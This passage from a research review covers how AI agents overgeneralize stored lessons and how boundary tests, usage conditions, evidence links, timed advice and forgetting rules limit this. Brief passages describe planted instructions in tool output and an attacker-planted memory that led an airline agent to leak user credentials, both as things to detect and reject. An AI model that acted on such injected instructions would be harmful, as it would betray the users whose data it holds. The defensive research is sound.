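If a lesson helps on the target tasks but fails elsewhere, the system checks whether a narrower precondition would exclude the failures. If so, it rewrites the precondition once and repeats the tests. For example, one lesson was to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". It failed 3 of the 16 boundary tests because some of those requests were to create a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The narrower version applied only when exactly one event matched and the user explicitly asked to change its time. It passed all 16 tests, though its gain on target tasks fell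 from 10.4 to 7.6 percentage points.

Another lesson was to act directly on urgent instructions in a tool's output. It sped up some tasks but failed 5 of 16 boundary tests, including some with planted instructions. No simple condition separated the safe cases from the dangerous ones, so the system rejected the lesson.

### "Never fuse" at the gate

The ban on fusion in GemForge, which followed one failure with jade and opal, shows how these tests work and what they could miss. Stated as a hypothesis, the ban applies whenever the agent is about to fuse two gems and is expected to keep the agent from making slag.

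This example covers only second-tier fusions and assumes, as before, that four of the ten pairs of unlike gems work. Excluding the pair of jade and opal leaves four pairs that work and five that fail. Each test offers the agent one of these nine pairs and scores 1 for a correct decision, which means fusing a pair that works or leaving alone a pair that doesn't. An agent that tries every pair scores 4/9 on average, and one that obeys the ban scores 5/9. The ban therefore passes the target test, with a gain of 0.11.

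The ban also passes the third test. The agent has never made a second-tier gem, so its archive contains no success that the ban would have prevented.

The remaining check is the boundary tests. The ban fails any test that uses a working pair, and 16 tests drawn at random from the nine pairs would include about seven with working pairs. But FGSE searches for boundary tests mainly near the edge of the stated precondition or just outside it, and the working pairs are well inside a precondition as broad as "any two gems". If the working pairs appeared only among the target tasks, the system would average them with the failing pairs and could store the ban.

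Scoring the tests by the value of the gems might prevent this. The ban would lower the average score on target tasks if a working fusion gained more than 1.25 times what a failed one lost.

If the boundary tests showed that the ban was too broad, the system could narrow it to "do not fuse jade with opal", which is the rule the original failure justified. But running those tests means fusing other pairs while the ban still forbids it, so the system needs a safe place to try them, such as a copy of the game.

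### How much do the tests help?

In one run, FGSE stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had improved the target tasks enough to pass the first requirement. These rejected lessons failed an average of 22.8% of their boundary tests, so a system that tested only for improvement would have stored many harmful lessons. The stored lessons failed 1.28% of their boundary tests. Under the default settings they should have failed none, so this run must have differed from those settings.

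The experimenters also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table includes success on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

| Version | Boundary tests failed | Stored lessons that did harm | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0% | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No boundary tests | 18.6% | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| Lessons in free text, without the four parts | 16.7% | 11.3% | 35.6% |
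| A language model as judge instead of a verifier | 13.8% | 9.4% | 36.7% |
| No narrowing of preconditions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 37.1% |

Part of the rise from 5.0% to 18.6% is to be expected, because a system that doesn't screen lessons with boundary tests will store more lessons that fail them. The share of harmful lessons, which nearly tripled, is better evidence because it measures damage on separate tasks.

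Replacing the verifier with a language model's judgement also made the method much less reliable. This is a serious limitation, because FGSE excludes any test that a program can't score, and many real tasks have no such program. What the verifier checks matters too. If it checked only whether the agent finished its task, it might well pass the note in *The Memory Trap* that a user doesn't want to be asked for confirmation.

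Sixteen tests are also too few to rule out occasional failures. A lesson that goes wrong in 10% of boundary cases would pass 16 random ones 19% of the time. It takes 59 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. *When Should Agents Remember?* proves a guarantee for a stricter version that allows for this uncertainty, but its experiments use a version that doesn't allow for it. Choosing the tests carefully helps, since eight targeted tests found about twice as many bad lessons as eight random ones.

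The comparisons with other methods are harder to interpret because they mix underlying models. FGSE achieved its best WebArena score, 39.8%, with DeepSeek-V3.1, while the best competing method scored 36.7% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, FGSE scored 39.2%, a lead of only 2.5 points. Its lead was larger on AppWorld, where it averaged 78.8% with DeepSeek-V3.1. ACE, a method that keeps an evolving playbook of advice in the agent's context, averaged 68.2% with the same model.

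### Learning when to use a lesson and when to avoid it

Testing lessons in advance requires suitable tasks. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DiscernMem, that instead determines a lesson's limits from what happens when an agent applies it. The system is for teams of agents with different roles. Each lesson belongs to one role and has one list of conditions for using it and another of conditions for avoiding it.

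After a task, the system runs the whole task twice more, once with only the lesson being tested and once with no lessons. The difference between the two scores is the lesson's effect. If the lesson is a ban on fusion, the run without it might include a fusion that works, which would show how much the ban lowers the score.

If the lesson did harm, a language model first checks the situation against the lesson's conditions for use and for avoidance. If the situation did not fit the conditions for use, or matched one for avoidance, the lesson itself may be sound, so the system keeps its wording and adds a new avoidance condition if it can identify one. For example, a rule for repairing code may be correct for bugs in the code but useless when the testing environment is broken.

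If the lesson did harm where it was supposed to apply, the model looks for a specific defect, such as a missing step. It proposes repairs and tests them on the current task and up to three earlier ones. A lesson's conditions for use can expand only after it has helped on several different tasks.

On planning tasks, the full system scored 29.15 out of 100. The score fell to 27.40 when the system ignored roles and conditions in choosing lessons and hid the conditions from the agents. It was 26.31 when the system instead accepted the first proposed repair without testing it, and 25.36 with both changes. On programming tasks, the scores in the same order were 81.35, 80.20, 79.50 and 78.80.

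Both parts therefore seem to help, but the effects are small. The first comparison also let agents retrieve lessons belonging to other roles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the conditions. All the experiments used one small model, Qwen3-4B.

Avoidance conditions can themselves be too broad, and DiscernMem can't correct them. It only adds conditions, and an avoidance condition overrides any evidence that the lesson would have helped. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that later successes can't overturn an avoidance condition. A single harmful use could therefore permanently suppress a good lesson in situations where it works.

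### Recording how much evidence a lesson has

Sometimes an agent trusts a lesson more than the evidence justifies. A lesson that has helped on its only use has a success rate of 100%, so ranking by success rate would put it above one that has helped 97 times out of 100. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) avoids this by representing a memory's usefulness as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

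They use the beta distribution, which has one parameter for evidence that the memory helps and another for evidence that it doesn't. With no evidence, both parameters are 1 and every degree of usefulness is equally likely. If each success adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second, the two memories compare as follows.

| Record | Distribution | Average estimate | Chance that the memory helps less than half the time |
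|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 use | Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 25% |
| 97 successes in 100 uses | Beta(98, 4) | 0.96 | almost 0 |

Their system, BEAM, uses a small trained model to predict the two parameters from the task and the memory together. It doesn't simply count successes, because a memory that is useful for one task may be useless for another. For instance, a recursive method that works on small programming problems may exceed the memory limits on large ones, so it should get a lower estimate there.

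BEAM chooses memories by *Thompson sampling*, which means it draws a random value from each distribution and takes the memories with the highest values. In the example above, the memory with one success would outrank the proven one about 8% of the time. BEAM therefore still occasionally tests memories that have little evidence, which reduces the hot stove effect.

Because the agent uses several memories at once, a success doesn't show which of them helped. BEAM reruns the task several times, leaving out a different memory each time. It credits a memory if the agent succeeds with all its memories but fails without that one, and blames a memory if the agent fails with all of them but succeeds without that one. BEAM uses these results to train the model that predicts usefulness.

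Across five sets of questions and programming problems, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 49.5% for the best rival and 48.2% without memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged 54.6%, compared with 52.1% for the best rival and 48.6% without memory. Its lead on some individual sets is small. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, for example, BEAM with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved three more than its closest rival.

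When Xu and colleagues chose memories by similarity alone, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this comparison. It also fell when they judged each memory by its effect on its own rather than by the effect of removing it from the full set. These results support estimating a memory's usefulness for each task, but the experiments don't include boundary cases, so they don't show whether BEAM prevents overgeneralization. The method also requires feedback on whether each answer was right.

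### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

Another way to limit a lesson is to let the agent check where it came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, first examined 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks they had solved in all three attempts without it. A language model compared each failure with a successful attempt and linked 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but didn't apply. In the rest, the agent misused a valid item or overlooked a better one.

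The WikiTrace system links each lesson to the full record of the original attempt and an explanation of why it succeeded or failed. The agent starts each task with all the lessons in its prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to look up the source whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson.

One example from PlanCraft, a test based on crafting items in Minecraft, closely resembles "never fuse". A lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. An agent with the links read the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. An agent with the same lessons but no links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

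Across eight sets of tasks, agents averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the linked records. Lee and colleagues also measured how often agents failed tasks that they usually solved without memory. The rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the linked records. It was 9.7% when agents repeated the tasks without memory, so many such failures are due to chance. But among the failures examined, wrong or inapplicable lessons caused 26 for agents with the lessons alone and 13 for agents with the linked records.

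Some of the improvement may have come from the instruction to check doubtful lessons, which only agents with links received. In three of the benchmarks, these agents did better even in runs where they never opened a source, and they reported using 19–28% fewer lessons in those runs. The instruction may therefore have made them more selective. Still, the advantage was larger when agents opened a source, especially after something had gone wrong.

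Links were particularly useful for lessons from failures. PlanCraft agents with only such lessons failed 9.3% of the tasks they usually solved, compared with 7.1% when they could check the sources. But lessons from failures led to better overall scores than lessons from successes on both benchmarks, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. Discarding lessons from failures would therefore have removed useful information.

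The main experiments used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GLM-5.3-flash on three sets of tasks, the links raised the average only from 90.9 to 92.7. WikiTrace costs about 17% more per task than using the lessons alone. It also puts every lesson in the prompt, which would not be possible with a very large memory.

### Showing a lesson only when its failure occurs

An agent may still misapply a sound lesson if it sees the lesson at the wrong time. "If repeated searches return nothing relevant, broaden the query" helps an agent that is stuck, but it can distract one that has found what it needs. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu et al., 2026) describes an agent on WebShop that had several recovery rules permanently in context. It found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

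Removing the lessons about failures from ACE's playbook raised average reward on 50 new WebShop tasks from 0.335 to 0.391. On Mind2Web Replay, where agents repeat recorded tasks on websites, the average share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643. The lessons therefore did more harm than good, although the shorter prompt may explain part of the improvement.

Sentry keeps these lessons outside the agent's context and uses them as follows.

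1. At each step, a language model checks the agent's five most recent steps for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions or claims that the observations don't support. If an action is invalid, Sentry just asks the agent for a valid one.
2. When it finds another kind of failure, it retrieves up to five lessons about similar failures and adds them to its advice to the agent.
3. Ten steps later, it checks whether the agent has recovered, without seeing the task's reward.
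4. It writes a new lesson only if the agent did recover.

Ji and colleagues then compared different ways of using the same playbook. All versions in the table except the unassisted agent have the same monitoring and repair system.

| Version | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted agent | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| No stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Fixed playbook, shown only after a matching failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
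| Fixed playbook, also permanently in context | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Playbook shown only after a matching failure, with new lessons added | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The two versions with a fixed playbook provide the clearest evidence about timing, because they had the same lessons. Keeping the playbook permanently in context lowered the WebShop reward from 0.364 to 0.296. The agent still did better than it did with no lessons, but it lost more than half of their benefit.

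The full system scored 0.495, well above the 0.391 that ACE scored without its failure lessons. Sentry also repairs invalid actions and adds lessons during the test, so the difference isn't due to timing alone.

Badly timed advice can be worse than none. When Ji and colleagues removed the check for whether the agent needed help, WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.136 on another set of tasks, below the unassisted agent's 0.170. In a separate test, they made two copies of an agent at each of 200 points where Sentry would have intervened, and gave advice to only one. The copy with advice recovered 60.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the copy without it. The advice improved the final score in 74 cases and lowered it in 25.

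Sentry agreed with human annotators in 86.0% of cases on whether to intervene, and in 81.8% on whether the agent had recovered. Some lessons in the playbook may therefore come from cases where the agent didn't recover. Still, accepting lessons without checking for recovery lowered WebShop reward from 0.468 to 0.343.

All these results come from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. Ji and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B on WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, where Sentry did better than four other systems that intervene during a task. They didn't repeat the comparison of permanent and timed lessons with the larger model, so it is unclear whether larger models are better at ignoring lessons that don't apply.

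Sentry also shows a lesson only after a failure has begun. This works for mistakes that an agent can recover from, such as a repeated search, but a warning about sending money to an unverified account has to reach the agent before it makes the payment.

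## Does deliberate forgetting help?

An agent can make a lesson safer to keep by testing it, adding conditions to it or timing its use, or it can forget the lesson. Designers usually add forgetting to save space, remove outdated facts or protect privacy. Most of their rules are poorly suited to overgeneralization because they remove memories that are old or rarely used, and an agent that overapplies an episode uses it often.

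| Rule | What the agent removes | Would it remove an overapplied vivid episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | Whatever it stored longest ago | Yes, eventually, though copies may remain |
| Time decay | Items it hasn't recalled for a while | Rarely, because each use resets the clock |
| Low use | Items it seldom retrieves | No, because it retrieves the episode often |
| Poor later outcomes | Items whose use tends to end in failure | Sometimes, if it can recognize the failures |
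| Contradiction | Items that newer evidence overturns | Rarely, because the episode really happened |
| User request | Items that a user asks it to forget | Only if the user knows which memory is to blame |

### Why a vivid memory can fade last

A widely copied decay rule comes from Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, who wanted a companion chatbot to forget in a natural way. They borrowed the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

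R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of the memory remains, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it, and S is the memory's strength. If t is in days, R after a week is about 0.001 for a memory with S = 1 and about 0.50 for one with S = 10.

Zhong and colleagues say forgetting depends partly on a memory's significance, but their rule doesn't include an importance rating. Every memory starts with a strength S of 1, and each recall adds 1 to S and resets the elapsed time t to 0. A vivid episode therefore starts no stronger than any other, but it gains strength quickly if the agent's retrieval method returns it often.

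*Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) applies the same rule and deletes any memory whose retention falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05, an unused memory lasts three days per unit of strength. Once the agent has recalled an episode twice, misapplying it once a week will keep it forever.

Other systems do favor vivid memories, even before the agent has used them. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory's strength, S, grows with importance and emotional salience as well as with use. If importance and salience each have a weight of 5, an unused memory that scores 1 on both has S = 10, and one that scores 0.1 on both has S = 1. After a week, the vivid memory has half its retention left and the other is gone. *FSFM* (2026) similarly describes a system that deletes the items with the lowest importance scores first when memory is full.

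Evidence on whether decay helps in general is mixed. *FadeMem* (2026) reports better retrieval with 45% less storage, using decay rates that depend on relevance and frequency of use. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports that in tests of another memory system, A-MEM, a forgetting curve saved space and time but substantially lowered task performance.

### Deleting by use or by results

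Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules, separately and together, on their hospital-records, driving and network-attack agents. The first rule deletes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The second deletes a record if the results of using it score too low on average after a minimum number of uses.

The scores came from the same evaluator, lenient or strict, that decided which attempts to store. The table shows success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

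| Evaluator | What the agent deletes | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Nothing | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Lenient | Rarely used records | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| Lenient | Records with poor results | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Lenient | Both | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
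| Strict | Nothing | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict | Rarely used records | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict | Records with poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict | Both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely used records shrank the stores by 60–85% and never lowered success by more than 1.5 points. Most records were therefore unnecessary, but removing them did little to improve decisions.

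Deleting records with poor results improved all three agents when the evaluator was strict. With the lenient evaluator, it lowered the network agent's success rate by 7.6 points, to well below the 60.3% the agent achieved with only its initial examples. In the final version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues point out that evaluations of later tasks can also serve as quality labels for stored records, so no separate labeling is needed. But those labels help only if the evaluations are reliable.

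Even a strict evaluator could miss an overapplied episode, because the rule uses a record's average result. Suppose an agent uses an episode 20 times, succeeding in 14 tasks within its scope and failing in 6 outside it. The average is 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 would keep the episode. A threshold of 0.8 would delete it, and the agent would lose its help with tasks within its scope.

The rule can also delete a useful record because the tasks it is retrieved for are hard. If a record raises success on a hard type of task from 30% to 45%, a threshold of 0.5 would still delete it. And when an agent retrieves four records at once, as the hospital agent does, a failure counts against all four.

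In GemForge, the agent scored 83 both before and after the ban on fusion appeared in its prompt. A rule based on falling scores would not have deleted the ban, because the agent had no successful second-tier fusion for comparison.

*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) compared forgetting rules using GPT-5 mini on ALFWorld's household tasks. In two runs of 100 tasks each, the agent completed an average of 86 tasks without memory and 97.5 when it kept every record. With room for only 50 records, it averaged 96 when it deleted the oldest first and 97.5 when it deleted those with the lowest scores on features such as success, specificity and frequency of use. In one of the runs, deleting records at random worked as well as deleting them by score.

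Reddy then added three failed attempts at the same task for every real record. Deleting the oldest records first left only about 12 real records among the 50, and the share of retrieved records that were relevant successes fell from 15.8% to 3.8%. With a tuned version of the scoring rule, that share barely changed, from 16.9% to 16.6%. Task success still differed little between the two methods, at 94 and 97 out of 100.

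The scoring rule had an advantage in this test because it penalizes failed attempts, and all the added records were failures. It could do worse with a vivid episode. It would give a high score to a lucky success that the agent keeps copying, because it rewards both success and frequent use, and it would penalize a serious failure even if the record contained a valuable warning.

### Contradicted memories and requests to forget

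Deleting memories that new evidence contradicts works better for stale facts than for overgeneralization. Suppose an agent fuses jade and opal, gets slag, and concludes that it should avoid all fusions. The record of that failure stays true however many other fusions succeed, and an agent that avoids all fusions never gets the success that would contradict its rule.

Even for stale facts, deletion is risky if the agent misjudges which ones are out of date. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, gave three models sets of about ten facts, some of them superseded or expired. When the labels marking outdated facts were all correct, deleting those facts raised accuracy by 18–23 percentage points. When Vinayaka changed half of the labels at random, deletion lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

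Wrongly deleting a current fact also did more harm than wrongly keeping an old one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 20% error rate, deletion still raised accuracy by 18.0 points when the only errors were keeping old facts, but by only 4.7 points when the errors were deleting current ones.

Vinayaka suggests trying deletion on similar questions first and using it only if it helps. Across six error rates, this gave 65.5% accuracy on new questions, compared with 64.1% for always deleting and 56.9% for never deleting.

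Users can also ask an agent to forget something, but current systems rarely do so properly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang et al., 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests, and none fully carried out more than 1.5% of them. The systems either left the information easy to extract or deleted far more than the user had asked. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found that MemPalace recalled facts well but failed all 385 tests of changing or removing them on command.

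Resistance to extraction matters more for privacy than for overgeneralization, because an assistant might reveal a memory under a jailbreak but no longer act on it in ordinary use. A bigger obstacle is that users may not know which memory to ask the assistant to forget. Someone whose catalogue merge went wrong is unlikely to tell the assistant to forget that they skim novels, even if that memory caused the error.

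### How replay buffers forget

Most reinforcement learning agents with replay buffers forget by age alone. The standard buffer holds the last million transitions and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. Even a striking event, such as a crash, eventually leaves the buffer, but by then the agent has trained on it several times, or perhaps hundreds of times with prioritized replay, and its effect on the network's weights remains.

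Later training can gradually weaken that effect, which helps when the agent was too cautious but is dangerous when its caution was justified. An agent that has learned to avoid a cliff stops falling off it, so its buffer eventually contains no falls. Training on other states may then raise the estimated value of stepping off the edge, until the agent tries it again.

A buffer could cover a longer period if it stored experience more compactly. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only one transition in ten works badly. Bootstrapping relies on the estimated value of the next state, and training never corrects that estimate if no remaining transition starts in that state. In a test with 1,000 transitions from Pinball, a simulated ball-steering task, these estimates grew steadily less accurate.

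Their method instead joins the records into a chain. It keeps a small buffer of recent transitions. As transitions leave the buffer, it replaces each run of ten with a single record containing the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action that came next. Each record ends where another begins, so training keeps correcting the estimates it relies on.

The agent did better with 100,000 records than with the full buffer of a million in six of twelve Atari games, equally well in one and slightly worse in five. With 20,000 records, it did at least as well as with the full buffer in five games but slightly worse overall.

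Chaining also preserves rare disasters better than random deletion. Keeping a random tenth of the transitions would lose a lone crash 90% of the time, whereas chaining includes the crash's penalty in a sum. However, chaining attaches that penalty to the first action in the run, which may have come nine steps before the mistake.

The method has another feature that could make it overvalue a lucky success. Old records show what a less skilled version of the agent achieved, so Panahi and colleagues offset this by giving more weight to returns above the current estimate than to those below it. If the weights are τ and 1 − τ, the learned value u satisfies

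(1 − τ) × E[max(u − G, 0)] = τ × E[max(G − u, 0)],

where G is the return and E is the average over possible outcomes. At τ = 0.5, u is the ordinary mean. For the earlier example of an action that pays 100 points once in 100 tries, τ = 0.9 gives a value of 8.3 instead of 1. If the action instead loses 100 once in 100 tries, its value is −0.11 instead of −1.

Panahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the method is unsuitable for highly random environments. They suggest lowering τ to 0.5 during training. In their experiments, only 4 of the 32 records in each batch came from the compressed store, which should also limit the bias.

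### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an episode from a text store doesn't delete the lessons an agent wrote from it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such systems write new memories with older ones in context, so a detail can pass into later notes without a record of its source.

In GemForge, deleting the record of jade and opal but keeping the ban would be worse than deleting nothing. The agent would still refuse to fuse gems, and it would lose the evidence that the ban is based on a single failure.

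*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion by planting random codes in past conversations. When the system deleted only the original text, attackers could still recover the code from the system's summaries in about 20% of cases, as often as when it deleted nothing. Recovery fell to zero when the system rewrote the summaries, removed the code from them, or replaced the code with a marker.

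Even deleting every complete copy of a memory may not prevent an agent from reconstructing it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had stored and deleted a secret with matched agents that had never seen it. When only separate pieces of the secret remained in memory, along with a public rule for combining them, the agents reconstructed it in 62–99% of cases.

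Both experiments measured whether someone could recover a secret, not whether a deleted episode still affects decisions. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this remaining influence *behavioral residue* and notes that research on editable memory systems has not tested it. For an overgeneralized episode, the residue could include later attempts in which the agent followed the faulty lesson. These are hard to find because they may never mention the lesson, and they can produce it again through error reproduction.

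### Losing the only warning

The memory of a striking failure may be an agent's only record of a real danger, and deleting memories that go unused can remove it. Suppose a warning about a type of payment fraud matters in one task out of 500, and the agent retrieves it only then. If the system deletes anything the agent hasn't used for 100 tasks, there is an 82% chance that the warning will be gone before the next fraud. An overgeneralized version that the agent retrieves for every payment would survive.

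Even an overgeneralized warning may be worth keeping. If a fraud would cost $10,000, and unnecessary caution costs $5 on each of 100 ordinary payments between frauds, the warning prevents a $10,000 loss for $500. As *Learning What to Remember* (2026) points out, deleting a memory does harm only when the agent later needs it, so a short trial could easily make deletion look harmless.

*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) shows that estimating how useful each memory is doesn't solve the problem either. It expresses a memory's usefulness for a given task as the chance that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much it helps once retrieved. A memory that the agent never retrieves therefore appears useless, however much it would help. The agent never retrieved 54% of the memories it needed in one set of long conversations and 67% in another. Deleting memories with low estimated usefulness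 was no better than deleting memories at random.

This resembles the hot stove effect, and the remedy is again to explore. Behnam and Wang reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly chosen memories. With two such places, 90 tasks and 32 memories, each memory gets five or six trials. The chance of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one rose from 54% to 66%.

However, a memory's usefulness on past questions didn't predict its usefulness on new ones. In the fraud example, six random trials would have only about a 1% chance of including a fraud. So the warning would almost certainly seem useless, and deleting it would end any chance of finding out otherwise.

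### Fading, narrowing and archiving

An agent can reduce an episode's influence without deleting it, for example by lowering its weight in retrieval. *Hierarchical Memory for High-Efficiency Long-Term Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a memory loses weight when a user rejects an answer based on it and gains weight when the user approves. Lowering the weight is easy to reverse, but it weakens the memory even in situations where it applies. It may also have no effect. If an agent retrieves four records and only three others resemble the task, it still retrieves the episode in full.

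Keeping a memory but marking it as doubtful has risks too. Vinayaka tested this with GPT-4o-mini by keeping every fact in the prompt, labelling each as current or outdated, and reordering them. When about 61% of the labels were right, the wrong ones misled the model, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than with no labels. Deleting the facts labelled as outdated lowered it by 9.8 points.

Narrowing a lesson's scope addresses overgeneralization more directly than forgetting does. "Do not fuse jade with opal" keeps everything the agent learned from the failure and leaves it free to try other pairs. Finding the right condition is difficult, and may require boundary tests like those FGSE uses. For a rare but serious danger, a narrow warning is usually better than one weakened by forgetting, because it keeps its full strength where it applies.

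Archiving keeps the episode but leaves it out of ordinary retrieval. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every earlier version of a memory but retrieves outdated ones only on explicit request. An archive preserves the evidence behind a lesson and lets the agent restore a memory it archived by mistake. But an archived warning can't prevent an accident unless something prompts the agent to look for it. Keeping a short, well-scoped lesson in active memory, linked to the archived episode, would avoid this problem.

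None of these alternatives is enough when a user wants information erased for privacy. The system has to delete the episode and everything derived from it, even if it loses a useful warning.

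## How can overgeneralization and its remedies be measured?

To know whether a memory misled an agent, an experimenter has to know what the same agent would have done without it. Suppose an agent that remembers a failed payment refuses to pay a supplier. The memory may have caused the refusal, but the agent might have refused anyway because of something in the invoice, or by chance. Experimenters can't distinguish these explanations from one run, so they run the agent twice from the same point, with and without the memory.

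### Removing one memory at a time

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a careful version of this method in *DriftGuard*. They designed it to find memories planted by attackers, but the comparison works the same way for genuine ones.

1. Just before the agent acts, the experimenters save its state, including its tools, its environment and the memories it has retrieved.
2. The agent continues from there to the end of the task.
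3. The experimenters restore the saved state, and a language model rewrites one memory to remove the suspect instruction while keeping the harmless facts. The agent then continues again with the same random seed.
4. They repeat the pair three times and record an effect if it appears in most of the repeats.

In one example, an airline-booking agent had five memories, one of which looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Neutralizing that memory was the only change that stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials. Another memory looked suspicious because it had unusual wording and received a lot of the model's attention, but it was harmless. Rerunning the agent with memories neutralized is therefore a better way to find the harmful one than reading them.

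Majority voting suits a detector, but it hides occasional effects. If a memory changes the agent's action in 30% of pairs, a vote over three pairs will record no effect 78% of the time. The share of pairs that differ is a better measure of overgeneralization. Pan and colleagues also don't count cases where neutralizing a memory makes the agent fail, so their score doesn't measure how a memory helped the agent. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an agent with four retrieved memories needs 15 continuations for each action.

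Removing one memory may also have no effect because another memory has the same influence. If two notes forbid fusing gems, deleting either one leaves the agent just as unwilling to fuse them. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by testing each memory alongside different sets of others, from none to as many as fit in the prompt. Of 1,041 comparisons on ALFWorld's household tasks, 86.9% showed no measurable change. A memory's similarity to the task did not predict its effect, but the average effect was about six times as large after a failure as at other times. Testing memories at random points will therefore usually show no measurable effect.

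Lessons derived from an episode also complicate measurement because they remain after the episode is removed. To handle this, *ReplayLens* (2026) describes rebuilding the agent's memory from a changed history, with the same memory-writing model and starting state, and then comparing later decisions. For a summary that the agent keeps rewriting, *HiMPO* (2026) undoes one update by restoring the previous version and letting the agent continue from there.

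The act of swapping a memory might also disturb an agent, regardless of what the new memory contains. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested this with robot control systems. When the experimenters replaced a robot's memory with one from the opposite version of the task, it tended to choose the wrong target. When they rebuilt the robot's own memory and put it back, it succeeded in 95 of 96 runs, so the act of swapping didn't cause the wrong choices.

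### Neutral memories and matched histories

Deleting a memory also shortens the prompt, which is why the tool-drift experiment compared trait memories with neutral ones as well as with none. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) used a memory about houseplants as the neutral condition in a study of which news outlets six models cited. The houseplant memory made no detectable difference, while memories about preferred outlets or distrust of the media did. But the experiment could have missed a small effect, since the estimated change for left-leaning outlets was −2.7 points, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to 2.0.

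A matched control can also show how much of an effect comes from a record of failure. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), models answered questions about fictional people and organizations by searching small sets of documents. In one experiment, the agent's context already contained ten search steps that had led to a dead end. In the control runs, it contained either ten neutral steps of the same form and length or no earlier steps. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the agent then switched to a more productive line of search.

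Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead end. The longer context therefore accounts for 13 percentage points of the drop and the dead end for the other 63.5. Of the other eight models in this comparison, seven also switched less often after a dead end than after a neutral history, by 3.6 to 17.4 points, and one showed no difference.

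Describing the failed work in the prompt as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. For eight of ten models, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 points or more. Claims that a feature of a memory has little effect need this kind of evidence, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting the wrong answer. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models detectably more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence at once, order had a detectable effect on only one of them. The two set-ups differ in several ways, but the contrast suggests that tests that don't require agents to search may underestimate how much early impressions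 matter.

Xiao and Yu also had a simulated user suggest a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models they analysed and had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The two GPT-5.6 models found less opposing evidence, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened it about as often as before but still made more mistakes. Telling MiniMax M2.5 to look for opposing evidence made the model open it 7 points more often but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. An experimenter who measured only which documents the model opened would have thought the instruction helped.

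The dead-end experiment measures persistence within one task rather than overgeneralization, because the failed searches were about the question the agent was still trying to answer.

### A test of one vivid episode

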